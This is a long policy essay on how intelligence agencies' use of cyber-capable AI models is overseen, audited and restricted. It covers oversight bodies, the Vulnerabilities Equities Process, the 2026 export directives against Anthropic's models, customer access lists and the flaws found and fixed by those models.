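An engineer who adapted the model for an NSA team would probably know what kind of device the tool attacked and how often it succeeded. The engineer might also notice if a tool built for foreign routers started sorting American phone numbers. But intelligence agencies tell people only what their task requires, so the engineer might never learn who owned the targeted router, who had approved the operation, or whether anyone had told the manufacturer about the flaw. The engineer also would not see the work of teams that used the model without help.

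### Who can inspect and who can stop an operation

| Check | What it can inspect | What it can stop | A case from its record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal approval | The plan, target and expected effects | The operation, before it starts | Mostly secret |
| Agency and Justice Department lawyers | Whatever officials show them | An operation, if officials heed the advice | In 2004, Justice Department lawyers forced changes to a warrantless surveillance programme that had run for over two years |
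| Inspectors general | Nearly all of the agency's records and staff | Nothing directly; they report and recommend | In 2013, the NSA's inspector general listed 12 cases of deliberate misuse of surveillance since 2003 |
| Congressional committees | Classified reports and briefings | Future work, by withholding money or changing the law | In 2014, the CIA's inspector general found that CIA staff had improperly accessed computers used by Senate investigators |
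| The surveillance court | Surveillance requests and the government's reports of its own errors | Surveillance that needs the court's approval | In 2011, it found part of an NSA programme unconstitutional, and the NSA changed it |
| Whistleblowers | Whatever they see at work | Nothing directly | In 2019, the acting intelligence director at first withheld a complaint from Congress that an inspector general had found credible |

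Only the first two checks regularly apply before a foreign hacking operation starts, and both belong to the executive branch. The surveillance court mainly protects Americans and people in the United States, so hacking a foreign official's computer abroad usually falls outside its jurisdiction. The Pentagon must notify the armed services committees of a sensitive military cyber operation within 48 hours, so the committees usually hear about it afterwards.

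The purpose of an operation also affects who approves it, even though the same exploit could be used to attack a system or to collect intelligence from it. In 2018, a presidential directive gave the defence secretary more freedom to approve military cyber attacks without other departments' agreement. Hacking to collect intelligence follows separate rules, under which the NSA can approve much of the work itself.

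The inspector general's 12 cases include employees who looked up the communications of partners or former partners. Several were discovered only because the employee confessed, in some cases during a lie detector test. The list shows that the NSA punished some misuse, but it probably leaves out cases where nobody confessed.

A contractor's employee, such as an engineer at an AI company, can take a complaint to an inspector general without breaking secrecy rules. The law on urgent complaints covers serious abuses and breaches of law. A use that broke only the supplier's terms might not qualify, and if those terms allow "any lawful use", there might be no breach to report.

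All these overseers also face what law professor Ashley Deeks calls the "double black box", a problem discussed on a Lawfare podcast. An agency's work is secret, and the model's reasoning is hard to follow even for people allowed to see it. An inspector can ask an analyst why they chose a target, but if a model chose it, the inspector needs a record of what the model received and did.

### The overseers' strength in 2026

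Several of these checks have lost people or independence since 2025. President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, including the Pentagon's. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone. The NSA's general counsel, its top lawyer, lost her post in July 2025 after a political activist criticised her. Successors can do these jobs well, but they know that their predecessors lost their posts. However, the president cannot dismiss members of the congressional committees or the surveillance court's judges, whom the Chief Justice selects.

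The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent agency with five seats, is further from full strength. The White House removed three members in January 2025, leaving one, according to EPIC (2025), a privacy advocacy group. Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025) reports that a judge ruled in May that two of the removals were illegal. Yet the 2026 entries in PCLOB's *Events and Press* name only one board member, Beth Williams.

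Without a quorum, the board cannot open or close projects, although its staff can continue work it has already approved, according to the news site The Record. Williams said in February 2025 that the board was "open for business", as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Watching the Watchers*. Its staff have since published reports, including one in 2026 on a major foreign surveillance programme. But the board cannot open a new project to examine how the NSA uses Mythos. Its mandate also covers only counterterrorism, so even with all five seats filled, it could not review the hacking of a Chinese ministry for ordinary intelligence.

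### How the government decides whether to keep a flaw

When an agency finds a previously unknown software flaw, it can tell the software's maker or keep the flaw for its own operations. The US government makes this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). "Equities" are the interests at stake, such as intelligence gathering, public security and trade. The process grew out of an internal NSA procedure and has had a public charter since 2017.

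Suppose an NSA team asks Mythos to examine a mail server used by a foreign ministry and by 50,000 American businesses. The model finds a flaw that lets an outsider read every message. Under the charter, the process runs roughly as follows:

1. The NSA confirms that the flaw is new and not public, then submits it with a recommendation to keep or disclose it.
2. The secretariat, which the NSA also runs, tells the other agencies within one business day. They have five business days to say whether the flaw affects them and whether they agree.
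3. If the agencies cannot agree, the Equities Review Board decides, by majority vote if necessary. Its members include the Treasury, the CIA and the departments of State, Commerce and Homeland Security. An agency that loses can take the dispute to the National Security Council.
4. If the board chooses disclosure, the NSA normally tells the maker, within seven business days where possible. If the board lets the NSA keep the flaw, it reconsiders the decision each year.

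The Treasury might point out that banks use the server. The NSA might answer that the ministry is planning an attack and that no other source provides as much information. Much then depends on whether someone else will find the flaw. If the server's maker has the same model, it may find and fix the flaw within weeks, and the NSA would gain little by keeping it secret. If a criminal group finds it first, the group can attack the businesses through a flaw that the NSA chose not to disclose.

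The public can see very little of the results. ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, from the office that coordinates US intelligence agencies, reports that the government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023. Agencies had submitted 29 of them that year, and the other 10 were older cases that the board had reconsidered. The appendix does not report how many flaws the government kept secret, so outsiders cannot calculate what share it discloses. The intelligence agencies also do not track how many of the disclosed flaws were fixed.

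The intelligence committees receive more detail, including how many flaws agencies submitted and how many they excluded from review, according to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*. Agencies may exclude a flaw because of a confidentiality agreement. *To Patch or Not to Patch* (Kenway and Garcia, 2021) explains that a company selling a flaw to the government can use such an agreement to limit disclosure. An agency that bought findings from a contractor running a cyber-capable model could face the same restriction. The paper also describes critics' concern that the NSA may influence the process by running its secretariat, but finds little public evidence that it has done so.

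### When a model finds hundreds of flaws

*Policy Pulse* (2026) reports that Mandiant, Google's incident response business, used an AI system to find more than 100 critical flaws in two days. That is more than twice the number the government disclosed in fiscal 2023. If the Equities Review Board spent 20 minutes on each of 500 flaws, it would need more than four working weeks. In practice, it would have to approve most recommendations without close review, so the agency that wrote them would in effect make the decisions.

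The flaws AI finds may also matter more. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery* that they are more likely to let an attacker run code on a machine remotely. This makes them more useful to a spy agency and more dangerous to everyone else.

Keeping many flaws also makes it more likely that outsiders will find some of them. Suppose each flaw has a 10% chance of being found by an outsider within a year. A single flaw will probably stay secret that year, but an agency that keeps 300 should expect outsiders to find about 30, and it cannot know in advance which ones. The true figure could be lower, since the models in Echo's small test flagged mostly different flaws, though an attacker could raise it by running a model hundreds of times.

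A government that disclosed everything at once, adding hundreds of flaws without helping to fix them, would mostly increase maintainers' backlog. By one count in 2026, Anthropic had reported 2,300 flaws to 392 open-source projects, and maintainers were known to have patched only 421.

In *After the Flood*, Healey and Daniel (2026) argue that the expected surge in flaws found by AI requires a new approach to keeping them for offensive use. The security company Rapid7 also wants the Vulnerabilities Equities Process updated. It proposes that vulnerability records show whether an AI system has demonstrated a working attack and whether attackers could combine the flaw with others, which would help a review board decide which cases to read first. *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) argues for coordinated disclosure across governments, software makers and the operators of critical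 systems. In *Revamping the Vulnerabilities Equities Process*, Willcockson proposes a law making disclosure the default.

Disclosure by default works best when there are a large number of flaws to review, because the board would have to discuss only those an agency asked to keep secret. The agency would have to justify keeping each one, and the rest would be reported to the makers of the affected products in order of severity. The agency would lose some secret ways into foreign networks, although many intrusions succeed through stolen passwords and unpatched machines. A White House order could set this default quickly, but a later president could revoke it just as quickly. The PATCH Act, a bill introduced in 2017, would have put the process into law, but it did not pass.

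On 14 July 2026, the government launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse in which agencies and companies use AI to find, confirm and fix flaws in critical systems. Participation is voluntary, according to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*. Experts interviewed for Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) said the government's promises were overblown, but that the programme could help organisations decide what to fix first.

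The order behind Gold Eagle gives the NSA's director a role in setting it up. Mondaq's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative For Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* notes that the launch announcement doesn't specify how long findings stay among participants or whether every flaw is shared in the same way. A company would have good reason to withhold its findings if it thought the NSA might use them before a fix was ready. A written ban on such use would remove that reason if someone independent could check compliance.

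### Exported arms and commercial spyware

Governments have tried before to hold other states to their promises about dangerous tools. When the United States exports weapons, the buyer agrees to limits on their use and transfer, and US officials carry out end-use monitoring. For the most sensitive items, such as shoulder-fired missiles, they check serial numbers and storage sites.

This method is better at finding missing weapons than misused ones. Between 2015 and 2021, the Pentagon administered at least $54.6 billion in military support to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which were fighting in Yemen. In 2022, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reported that the State Department could not show it had investigated any possible unauthorised use of the equipment, even though reports of air strikes on civilians had been appearing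 for years.

Even inventory checks on supplied weapons can fall behind during a war. In January 2024, the Pentagon's inspector general reported that inventories were overdue for 59%, by value, of the closely monitored equipment sent to Ukraine, though this was not evidence of theft. Penalties for misuse are rare, which is partly why a case from 1982 remains a prominent example. That year, the United States stopped sending cluster shells to Israel after their use in populated parts of Lebanon, and the ban lasted six years.

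Governments buy commercial spyware to break into phones. Outsiders have uncovered many abuses of it because victims can hand their phones to researchers. WhatsApp detected attacks on about 1,400 devices in 2019 and traced them to spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group. In Poland, prosecutors said in 2024 that the previous government's agencies had used NSO's Pegasus spyware against 578 people, though some of those may have been lawful targets.

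Penalties for spyware abuse have fallen mainly on the sellers, while the government customers who chose the targets have mostly avoided punishment. The United States put the spyware maker NSO on a trade blacklist in 2021, and in 2023 it barred federal agencies from using spyware that posed certain security or human rights risks. In 2025, a jury ordered NSO to pay WhatsApp about $168 million, but the judge cut the punitive damages to about $4 million and banned NSO from targeting WhatsApp.

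A case from Italy most closely resembles the problem of overseeing a model on a classified network. In early 2025, WhatsApp warned roughly 90 people, including an Italian journalist, that someone had targeted them with spyware made by Paragon, another Israeli company. Paragon said it had offered the Italian government a way to check whether the spyware had been used against the journalist, and that it ended its contracts in Italy when the government declined. Italy disputed parts of this account.

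Italy's parliamentary intelligence committee then investigated. It found that every use of the spyware left a record on the customer's server that Paragon could not read and the customer could not delete. The committee examined the agencies' records and found no sign that they had targeted the journalist. This did not establish who had, but it shows that an outside body can use a log to answer a specific question even when the log is kept secret from the supplier.

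The true rate of detection in either field is unknown, because no one knows how many breaches went unnoticed. The contrast still suggests that discovery depends on who holds the evidence. Evidence of a missile's misuse is left in the war zone, while evidence of hacking is left on the victim's phone. The victim of an exploit written by a model may recover the code, but it will not show which model wrote it or who approved its use. That evidence would be in the agency's own records.

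### Auditing a model on a classified network

A useful audit starts with a complete record of each session: the user's code number, the model version, the prompts and answers, any programs the model ran, and the number of the approved operation. The agency should collect this record outside the model, because a log built into one supplier's product would miss any work that moved to another's. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, is building systems that let operators switch between models.

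The agency must not be able to rewrite the log unnoticed. One method is to give each record a short digital fingerprint calculated from its contents and the fingerprint of the record before it. If someone later changes or deletes a record, the fingerprints after it no longer match. An administrator could recalculate them all, so each day the agency should send the latest fingerprint, which reveals nothing about the operation, to someone outside its control, such as an inspector general at another department.

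A log that no one has altered can still omit some use. Reviewers can compare the computing time recorded in the log with the time the chips were running, since a large gap would suggest unlogged use. They can also compare the flaws found in the logged sessions with those reported to the products' makers or the Equities Review Board. If the model found 400 flaws and the agency can account for only 250, the agency should explain the other 150.

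Reviewers cannot read every session, and a purely random sample will probably miss rare abuses. Suppose an agency runs a million sessions a year and 20 of them break the rules. A reviewer who reads 3,000 at random has about a 6% chance of seeing at least one of the 20. Suppose also that 2,000 sessions produced a working exploit and that all 20 bad ones are among them. A reviewer who reads a random 300 of those 2,000 has about a 96% chance of seeing at least one. Reviewers should therefore spend most of their time on the riskiest sessions, but also read a smaller random sample of the rest so that analysts cannot learn which sessions will not be reviewed.

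The reviewers need clearances for the specific operations, enough technical skill to recognise an exploit, and the right to question analysts. The unit they inspect should not choose them or control their careers. They would fit best in an inspector general's office, alongside outside specialists on fixed terms. Supplier engineers could explain the model's behaviour, but they should not judge whether the agency has complied, because their employer wants to keep the agency as a customer.

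Findings also have to reach someone who can act on them. Reviewers could send a serious finding to the agency's head and the intelligence committees on the same day, with a short deadline for a written reply. The supplier needs much less information. Each year, the reviewers could tell it whether they had found use outside the agreed limits, which would help it decide whether to deliver the next version.

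The public could get totals, such as the number of sessions reviewed and breaches found. ODNI already publishes yearly surveillance statistics, including figures for 2023, which shows that agencies can publish some numbers about secret work.

Agencies have a serious objection to such a log because it would gather targets, methods and exploits in one place, and these have been stolen from guarded buildings before. Each additional reviewer is also another person a foreign intelligence service could recruit. An agency can reduce the danger by keeping the log inside the agency and having reviewers read it there. It can also store exploits separately, since reviewers can usually judge an operation from its purpose, target and approval without the working code. Some risk remains, but without detailed records an agency would struggle to catch a dishonest analyst.

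The need for speed is a stronger objection to requiring approval in advance than to logging, which takes no time from an operator. A team trying to stop an attack on a hospital may have only minutes. Under British law, a senior judge must normally approve a hacking warrant before an intelligence agency uses it, but in an urgent case the agency can start first and get the judge's decision within three working days. If the judge refuses, the agency must stop as far as it reasonably can.

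Reviewing an operation afterward cannot undo all the damage it caused. The NotPetya malware spread to companies around the world within hours. An operating unit should therefore get outside approval before using any exploit that can spread without further human action, even when time is short.

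## Deciding who is on the list and withdrawing access

In April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own customers for cyber-capable models. By July, according to anonymous sources, both needed US government approval for their partner lists. This creates a conflict of interest, because the government can cut off customers that compete with its own agencies for the computing capacity to run the models.

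### Who can add or remove a customer

| | How it can add a customer | How it can remove one | Main limit on its power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Approves the application | Closes the account | Cannot switch off a copy on a classified network |
| Cloud company | Offers the model through its own service, if the developer agrees | Suspends the customer's cloud account or stops offering the model | The customer may be able to use another cloud or go to the developer |
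| Commerce Department | Exempts a named organisation from needing an export licence | Requires a licence | Can permit access but does not provide it |
| White House | Asks the developer to include an organisation | Asks the developer to leave it out | A request has no legal force |

An objection from any one of the parties involved can be enough to keep a customer out. Amazon had several roles in June. It warned the government about Fable 5, but it is also an investor in Anthropic and sells access to Claude. It also supplies Anthropic's computing power, as *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out. Nothing public suggests that Amazon had a commercial motive for its warning. But the large cloud companies also build their own AI models, so a developer's contract with them should require them to report any flaw to the developer at the same time as they report it to the government.

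### The White House objection in April

In April, Anthropic proposed giving Mythos Preview to roughly 70 more organisations, which would have brought the total to about 120. The White House opposed the plan. Hindustan Times' *White House Opposes Anthropic’s Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model*, a reprinted *Wall Street Journal* report, cites unnamed people who said that officials were concerned about security and that some also feared Anthropic did not have enough computing power to serve the additional organisations without hampering the government's own use. Lowenkron and Anderson (2026), in *White House opposes Anthropic plan to expand Mythos AI technology access*, report that an unnamed administration official confirmed the objection.

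The security concern was reasonable. If each customer carried a 1% yearly risk of a leak, going from 50 customers to 120 would raise the yearly chance of at least one leak from about 40% to 70%. The concern about computing power is a weaker reason to keep others out, because a developer can reserve capacity for the government and make other customers wait when the service is busy. That concern also applies mainly to agencies that use the shared service, since a copy on a classified network runs on its own chips.

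Neither report mentions any legal power behind the White House's objection, but Anthropic still waited until June to add more organisations. After weeks of work with the government and others, it announced that it was adding about 150 in more than 15 countries, twice as many as the White House had opposed.

### The executive order of 2 June

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order that President Trump signed on 2 June, gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. It has three main parts:

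- A developer can ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, using classified tests of the model's cyber capabilities.
- The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it goes to other trusted partners.
- The government helps the developer choose those partners.

The order says none of this authorises a mandatory licence for new models. But it makes the head of an agency that wants to use these models responsible for deciding which ones the framework covers.

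The 30 days could also give the NSA a head start on the companies that have to fix flaws. If the NSA received a model on 1 September and the maker of a popular mail server received it on 1 October, the NSA would have a month to search the server's software for flaws with the model before the maker could do the same. The order says suitable restrictions on use should apply to this early access. A developer could therefore ask for terms that limit the government to testing the model during this period and require it to report any flaws it finds to the makers of the affected software.

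### The directive of 12 June

Ten days later, the government turned to a compulsory measure. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, three days after it launched Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Bloomberg saw a copy of the letter, which required the company to apply for an individual licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Amazon's report of a Fable 5 jailbreak apparently prompted the letter.

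The department used an "is informed" letter, which can impose a licence requirement on one company immediately and without public consultation. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies three ways in which the law firm considers this use new:

1. The department treated the model itself as controlled technology. An earlier rule, which the Trump administration did not enforce, had covered only weights.
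2. It treated use over the internet as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that remote access to software was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands.
3. It relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but applied the restriction to foreigners from every country.

The second point is probably the weakest part of the government's case, because the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to give the department power over remote access. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, but the government has since lifted the controls, so a court may never settle the question. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the department's head of export controls, told a House committee in July that no other agencies had reviewed the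 measure and that the law did not require a review.

Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. An online service can see a customer's payment details and network address, but neither establishes citizenship. One company login may also serve automated programs and hundreds of employees. Even checking passports would not have been enough, because US export rules generally treat lawful permanent residents like citizens.

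Anthropic could probably have sorted its few Mythos 5 customers within days by asking each organisation to certify its users, but it had no comparable way to sort Fable's public users. The withdrawal also took Mythos 5 from vetted defenders, who were already allowed to use the capabilities that the jailbreak was said to expose. Cutting them off did not strengthen Fable's safeguards, although it may have addressed a separate worry about foreign access. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration across the security industry.

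The directive could even have slowed the repair. Rozenshtein warned that export controls might keep some of Anthropic's foreign researchers away from the models they needed to fix.

### How the NSA lost access

According to anonymous sources in Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, some NSA analysts learned in June that they would lose access to Mythos, even though a nationality rule should have had little effect on the agency, which employs US citizens. One source said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under previous arrangements.

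A US official told the defence editor of *The Economist* that the NSA's red teams had lost access to Mythos because their authority to use it came through Project Glasswing. The official also said that Senator Warner's remark about Mythos breaking into classified systems had misrepresented a red-team test of internal networks. If this account is right, the order interrupted work to find weaknesses in the government's classified systems.

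An agency that gets a model through the same programme as private companies can lose access when those companies do. It should identify the contract and technical route each of its teams depends on, and arrange a second route for the teams whose work cannot stop.

### Restoration and the current framework

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again on 26 June. The letter allowed the company to provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions named in an annex, including major companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic could also use the model, so the government had in effect replaced a rule about nationality with a list of approved organisations.

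Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". A hospital on such a list could lose access overnight even if it passed all of Anthropic's checks. On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. OpenAI said that the government had asked it to limit the launch and that it had shared the partners' names with officials.

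On 30 June, a third letter ended the licence requirement for both Anthropic models. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the standoff lasted 18 days. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July through Anthropic's own services, while customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft had to wait for access to return on each cloud. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to help with testing, and significant computing power for its testing and research. Other customers will therefore share Anthropic's capacity with a government that also influences who may use it.

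Accounts of what happened next conflict. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) relays a CNBC report, based on anonymous sources, that the partner lists for Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak now needed government approval through the Gold Eagle clearinghouse. According to Quartz (2026), a White House official denied that the administration approves releases and said that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

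Both accounts could be accurate if companies submit their lists voluntarily because they fear another directive. OpenAI's statement about GPT-5.6 confirms that the government influenced at least one launch. Under Anthropic's published rules, the US government helps review every applicant for the company's highest cyber tier. There is less evidence that officials can veto every customer in the lower tiers.

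The administration finished its framework in August but did not publish it. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that only a select group of companies would know the details. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In early November, The Information, a technology news site, reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it. An organisation that loses access may therefore be unable to find out which rule it failed to meet.

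Six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have signed an AI accord with the US administration. On 3 December they agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These commitments concern how companies monitor their models and do not specify who may use a restricted one.

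### Civilian agencies and allies

The NSA was reportedly using Mythos Preview in April. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian federal networks and helps the operators of power, water and hospital systems, got full access only around 10 June, according to *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Even then, it had no clear guidance from the White House. *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that technology leaders at other agencies had the same complaint.

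The delay mattered to many organisations besides CISA. The executive order gave the agency 30 days to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. CISA had to plan this when it had about a week more experience with Mythos than the hospitals did. The June directive named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5, so it did not affect CISA's model.

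Allied organisations' access also depended on a decision by the US government. The June expansion of Glasswing covered more than 15 countries, but access was first restored only to US institutions. Semafor reports that European and other allied officials were frustrated at depending on US decisions, and that the US government was concerned about partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department lifted the controls but kept the power to withdraw access again.

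The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, waited longest for access. Anthropic proposed it in late May, but the two sides argued for months over its type and scope, and the US restrictions complicated the talks. ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, as Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports, though it did not get the newer Mythos 5.1. The EU could use OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime, so it did not depend entirely on Anthropic, but it still depended on American companies.

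Britain had better access at first, then temporarily lost some of it. AISI tested Mythos Preview in April and Fable 5 before its June launch, but did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before its release. A British government source told the *Financial Times* that security officials feared this would happen again, according to ECO's *Meses depois do lançamento, Anthropic disponibiliza Mythos à União Europeia* (2026). AISI later tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2.

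ENISA and AISI got the model to test it. Testing helps a government understand the danger, but it does not give the country's banks and water companies access, because they need separate approval as customers. An ally negotiating for access should ask for both testing access and customer access, and for a commitment that covers later versions.

Uncertain access may lead allies to choose other suppliers. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, argues that each unpredictable pause pushes companies and governments towards Chinese models, which are cheaper and nearly as good. A ministry that fears a sudden cut-off may accept a slightly weaker open-weight model because no foreign official can switch it off.

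### Steps for an orderly withdrawal

A developer should match the speed and extent of a withdrawal to the reason for it.

| Reason | What to cut first | How quickly | What can usually continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen login | The affected account and anything it is running | Minutes | Everyone else's access |
| Jailbreak of the public version | The affected function, or the public version if the jailbreak is broad | Hours | Vetted customers' work |
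| Suspected misuse by a customer | Its riskiest permissions, such as exploit writing | Hours | Patching and urgent repairs, under closer watch |
| New law or government order | Whatever the order covers | As much notice as the order allows | Older models and uses the order does not cover |

No published procedure covers a withdrawal from customers that include intelligence agencies. The events of June suggest the following steps:

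1. **Define the scope.** The developer lists the models, customers and cloud services affected, and asks the authority behind an order to confirm the list in writing. It should also ask whether vetted organisations can certify their own users.
2. **Notify customers.** Each customer needs a contact who can act at night and at weekends, since the June letter arrived on a Friday evening. The notice should say what will stop, when, and which models remain available. If the developer suspects an intruder, it should close the account first and warn the customer by telephone, because the intruder may be reading the account's messages.
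3. **Revoke credentials.** The developer cancels passwords, software keys and open sessions, and stops any AI agents that are still working. Each cloud company has to do the same on its own service. If there is no sign of an intruder, agents should get time to reach a safe stopping point, because an agent halfway through installing a patch could leave a server broken.
4. **Deal with copies on isolated networks.** The contract should name the official who will disable the copy, set a deadline, and require two people to sign a record that they deleted the weights and any backups. If the reason for withdrawal is a rule about nationality, the agency may only need to remove foreign staff, such as visiting officers from an allied service.
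5. **Keep essential defence running.** Customers should test an older model in advance as a replacement. For urgent work that the older model cannot do, the developer's own cleared staff could run the restricted model and hand over only the fixes, or the authority could grant an exemption for a few days.
6. **Protect unfinished findings.** Customers may hold reports of flaws that nobody has fixed. They should finish sending them to the software's makers and delete exploits they no longer need. The developer should save its records before the 30-day limit erases them, if it needs them for an investigation.
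7. **Restore access in stages.** Vetted defenders of critical systems should come back first. The developer should then tell everyone what it changed, so that customers can decide how far to rely on the model again.

An agency or company can rehearse most of this by switching the model off for an afternoon and seeing which work stops.

### Who should control the list

A developer knows its model best and can see how most customers use it, so it can approve a small security firm in days and close a suspicious account in minutes. But it earns money from the customers it admits. It may also lack information that only an intelligence agency has, such as a telecommunications company's hidden ties to a foreign state. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the developer refused an applicant for security reasons or because the applicant was a competitor.

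A government licence would let officials use secret intelligence about applicants and apply one rule to every developer. Elected governments are also more accountable than companies for national security. In the June episode, the Commerce Department restored some access within two weeks, which it said showed that it could resolve concerns quickly. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) itself supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, provided a law sets out a transparent and fair process.

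Officials could misuse the list for other purposes. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that a government able to block a company's revenue can extract concessions from it. The liberal Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) raises the possibility that an administration could secretly give a new model to its own party's committee and refuse it to the other party's. The Center accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and offers no evidence of such favouritism, but outsiders could not rule it out because the framework is unpublished.

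The NSA's conflict of interest makes a licence harder to trust, because the agency benefits when the makers of software it wants to break into don't have the model it uses. An NSA official could sincerely believe that a shorter list is safer and still misjudge the balance of risks and benefits.

An independent body could separate these interests. The article in War on the Rocks calls for a formal body of the kind the June order was written to avoid. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* accepts that some technical tests should stay secret, but argues that the government should publish which types of capability make a model "covered", what evidence it requires and how the NSA's director decides. A rejected customer could then show that it met the standard.

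The Commerce Department's AI testing centre is the closest thing the United States has to a body that could do this job, but it is too weak. América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, an Associated Press report, puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre also has no permanent director. Two anonymous former officials said it was recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people hope the change will bring the centre more attention and money, but reporting to the White House would also make it harder for the centre to say that a restriction is unjustified.

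A new body would not remove every conflict. It would need secret information from the NSA to judge applicants, and engineers who understand the models, many of whom have worked for the developers. The president could leave its seats empty, as has happened at the privacy oversight board. The new body might also take weeks to make a decision that a company could make in a day.

Dividing the work among the developer, an independent body and the government would probably be safer than giving any one of them control of the whole list. The developer could approve and suspend customers under published criteria. The independent body could set those criteria, hear appeals and decide which models the criteria cover, with advice from the NSA. The government could order an emergency suspension for, say, 14 days, after which it would lapse unless the independent body or a court had seen the evidence and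 agreed to extend it. Officials who want to use a model would have no part in deciding who else gets it.

Congress would have to create most of this. In the meantime, a developer could publish its criteria and reserve a fixed share of its computing power for defenders outside the government. It could also record every official request to add or remove a customer, and the reason given, so a court or congressional committee could later check how the government had used its influence.

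## Weighing the benefit of sharing against the cost of a leak

Whoever controls the access list has to judge whether sharing a cyber-capable model does more good than harm. Sharing helps defenders fix flaws before attackers find them, but the model could leak or be misused. Both the benefit and the harm depend on how soon attackers can get an equally good model elsewhere.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

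The best public record of the benefit of sharing comes from Project Glasswing. Anthropic reported that by 22 May 2026, about six weeks after the launch, the project's roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity.

Repairs are better evidence of benefit than discoveries, because an attacker can still use a flaw that has been found but not fixed. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws its partners had fixed in total. The clearest case is Mozilla, which found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. That was over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

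Companies can fix their own code quickly. Claude Security customers patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. They used Opus 4.7, which was on general sale, so their results support using AI for defence but don't show that anyone needed a restricted model.

Open-source software takes longer because volunteers maintain much of it. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its models have found there. On 2 November, it stood as follows:

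| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Found by Claude models, not necessarily real | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Known to have a fix | 629 |

Maintainers had fixed about 12% of the flaws reported to them. Those reports include 3,225 that Anthropic sent them directly without an outside check, so some will be false alarms. An earlier count in 2026 had 421 fixes for 2,300 reports, or 18%, so fixes have increased but reports have increased faster.

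In May, Anthropic said the number of fixes was low because many reports were recent, some maintainers had probably fixed flaws without announcing it, and the rest had more reports than they could handle. A serious bug took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

The flaws may also matter less than Anthropic's first ratings suggested. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Maintainers had patched 18 of the published findings before Anthropic reported them. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, but anyone can check these figures against Anthropic's public ledger.

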